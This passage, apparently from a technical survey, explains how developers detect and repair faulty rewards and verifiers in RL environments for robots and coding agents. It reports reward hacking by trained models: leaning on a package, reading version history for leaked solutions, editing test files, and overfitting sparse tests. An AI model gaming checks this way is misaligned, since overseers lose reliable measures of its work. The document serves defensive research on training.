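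In the package task, the robot soon achieved a success rate of 100%, but by leaning its torso against the package. Lee and colleagues measured how well behaviour followed the instruction by having GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale, which they converted to a score from 0 to 1. The leaning robot scored 0.30. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and changed the reward for moving the package, in essence as follows:

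```
reward = forward_progress                                                 # before
reward = forward_progress * min(left_hand_contact, right_hand_contact)    # after
```

The revised reward gave the robot nothing for progress unless both hands touched the package. Its alignment score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward.

It is debatable whether this repaired a mismatch. The instruction requires contact but doesn't mention hands. Throwing the package clearly violates it, but leaning on the package arguably doesn't. GPT-5 added the requirement to use both hands when it split the instruction into subtasks, so the new reward may rule out a legitimate way of doing the task. GPT-4.1's higher rating doesn't settle the question, because a second language model may have the same bias as GPT-5 about how people push things.

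Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 on alignment and Eureka scored 0.47, but Eureka succeeded more often (52% against 42%). Most of the gain in alignment comes from analyzing the videos. On two tasks that Lee and colleagues studied in more detail, adding video analysis to Eureka's method raised the alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82. The method takes a lot of compute, since it trains eight candidate functions in each of five rounds, or 40 runs for a single humanoid task. With one candidate per round instead of eight, the average alignment score on the two tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46.

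### Audits of individual attempts

In many environments for language models, the verifier's verdict is both the reward and the only measure of success. The two always match, even when the verifier is wrong, so a developer needs a separate check of individual attempts.

*MiMo-V2.6* checks for wrong rewards when preparing coding tasks. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent receives the task statement, the tests, the reference solution and the full record of the attempts. It first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its judgement with the reward. A disagreement in either direction marks the task for further review, since the auditor can also be wrong.

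For office tasks, the developers collect attempts from models of different ability. A reviewing agent then loosens criteria that reject valid work and tightens those that accept incomplete work. Another agent searches the coding environments for leaked solutions and other exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen in training. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

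The audits continue during training, because the model may find shortcuts that the search missed. If a grading agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets the reward to 0 before the algorithm computes the group average. *MiMo-V2.6* uses the reward minus this average as the starting advantage. Suppose a group of 16 attempts consists of four honest solutions, four copied ones and eight failures. Without the correction, the average is 0.5, and honest and copied solutions both get an advantage of +0.5. With the correction, the average falls to 0.25, so honest solutions get +0.75 and copied ones get −0.25.

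The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. This figure counts only the hacks that the grader detected, so the true share could be higher. Setting a hack's reward to 0 leaves the loophole open, so the developers also use the audits to improve the environments.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another system for training coding agents and reports how often faults occurred before its developers added defences. The incidence was 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the project's version history and 2.4% to 19.4% for editing test files. In another fault, with an incidence of 2.5%, the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. Scoring a run in which the agent did nothing would probably have exposed this fault. The developers also made failed installations produce an error instead of a reward of 0, because a 0 would have penalised the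 agent for broken software.

### Build, review and rebuild

Huang and colleagues' system, *EnvOpt*, combines trial attempts with code review. A main agent studies the failures of the model being trained and specifies environments that should help. A builder agent then writes each environment, its tasks and its verifier. The model attempts some of the tasks, and an independent reviewer examines the code, the test results and the attempts.

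The reviewer either accepts the environment or explains what is wrong. Programming faults go back to the same builder, while problems with the specification or difficulty go to the main agent. Each environment gets at most three rounds of review before training. After training, the main agent uses the results to plan the next batch.

The earlier task of archiving files before deleting them shows how the review works. The task forbids unrequested side effects, but the reviewer found that the first verifier accepted a run with an extra archive. The repair amounts to this:

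```
# first version
success = requested_archives_exist

# repaired version
success = final_files == expected_files
          and only_authorised_archives_and_deletions
          and every_archive_came_before_its_deletion
```

The reviewer then checked that the verifier rejected the run with the extra archive and still accepted a correct run. The second check matters because a verifier that rejected every run would pass the first.

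The repaired rule could still be too strict. An agent might create a temporary file and then remove it, leaving exactly the expected files. The check on deletions could reject this run, although the task statement doesn't make clear whether a temporary file counts as a side effect. A third test run would show whether the verifier rejects such a run, but someone would still have to decide whether it should.

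Huang and colleagues compared *EnvOpt* with an unaided Codex agent that used the same main model, GPT-6 Astra, and the same number of tasks per round. They also tested a set of environments that Codex generated once and never revised. The table gives average scores on three tool-use benchmarks.

| Model in training | Before training | Unaided Codex | Fixed environments | *EnvOpt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
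| 4 billion parameters | 22.1% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 28.6% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 36.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | 32.2% | 31.0% | 34.7% | 38.5% |

Training on the unaided agent's environments made all three models worse on average, while training on *EnvOpt*'s improved them by 6 to 16 points. Correct rewards are only one possible reason, because *EnvOpt* also analyses the model's failures more thoroughly and tracks which environments helped. In 58.5% of its tasks, the attempts in a group earned different rewards, so GRPO could learn from them, compared with 21.4% of the unaided agent's tasks.

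An experiment with the smallest model enabled one component at a time. Environment construction with review beat the unaided agent on all three benchmarks, but it was never the best single component. Failure analysis did best on two benchmarks, and result tracking did best on the third. The full system beat the best single component by 2 to 6 points.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repaired rewards, because the construction component also includes planning and feedback on difficulty. The direct evidence that *EnvOpt* repairs faults consists of three case studies: the archives, the irreversible post and the ambiguous booking. Huang and colleagues don't report how many faults the reviewer found, missed or introduced. Those numbers would be useful, because the corrections in ARPG, the generator of robot environments, repaired 130 faults but introduced 30 new ones.

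### What a repair can miss or break

A repair based on observed attempts can fix only the faults those attempts reveal. If a model uses a loophole in 1% of its attempts, four trial attempts have about a 4% chance of showing it. Five hundred attempts would almost certainly show it, but somebody would still have to recognise it. The model may also start using a loophole only after the trial, as training changes its behaviour.

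*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore continues to repair tests during training. In one programming task, the tests covered only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the right answer is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, but the right answer for 15 is 5. The system tried further inputs and looked for disagreements, which doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. On 32 tasks with only two or three sample tests each, it added tests 88 times, and the rate of reward hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

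Running each new test to check it also makes repairs more reliable. In a later version of the audit of coding environments, Rajan obtained verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that had earned reward in one coding agent's training data. Earlier, most of the generated tests had rejected the correct solution. But a test that catches one wrong fix may still miss others.

Sometimes the better repair is to change the task statement. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) treats the bug report, the tests and the reference patch as three descriptions that should match, and includes a repair in which an agent may rewrite only the bug report. If the tests require an exact warning message that the report never mentions, adding the message to the report makes the task fair. But a rewrite can also make a fault part of the task. If the statement said that the agent keeps its score after dropping the parcel, the missing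 breakage line in the parcel code would no longer be a mismatch, but the warehouse owner would still have broken parcels.

A repair can make the code wrongly reject correct work, as when *EnvOpt*'s revised booking verifier briefly required a question mark. In the parcel task, a programmer who noticed agents smashing parcels beyond the gate and keeping 0.5 might decide to score every undelivered parcel as 0. This would correct all the runs that prompted the repair, but it would also penalise agents that only ran out of time. To catch this error, the programmer has to rerun the earlier tests after the repair, including the one in which the agent opens the gate and waits.
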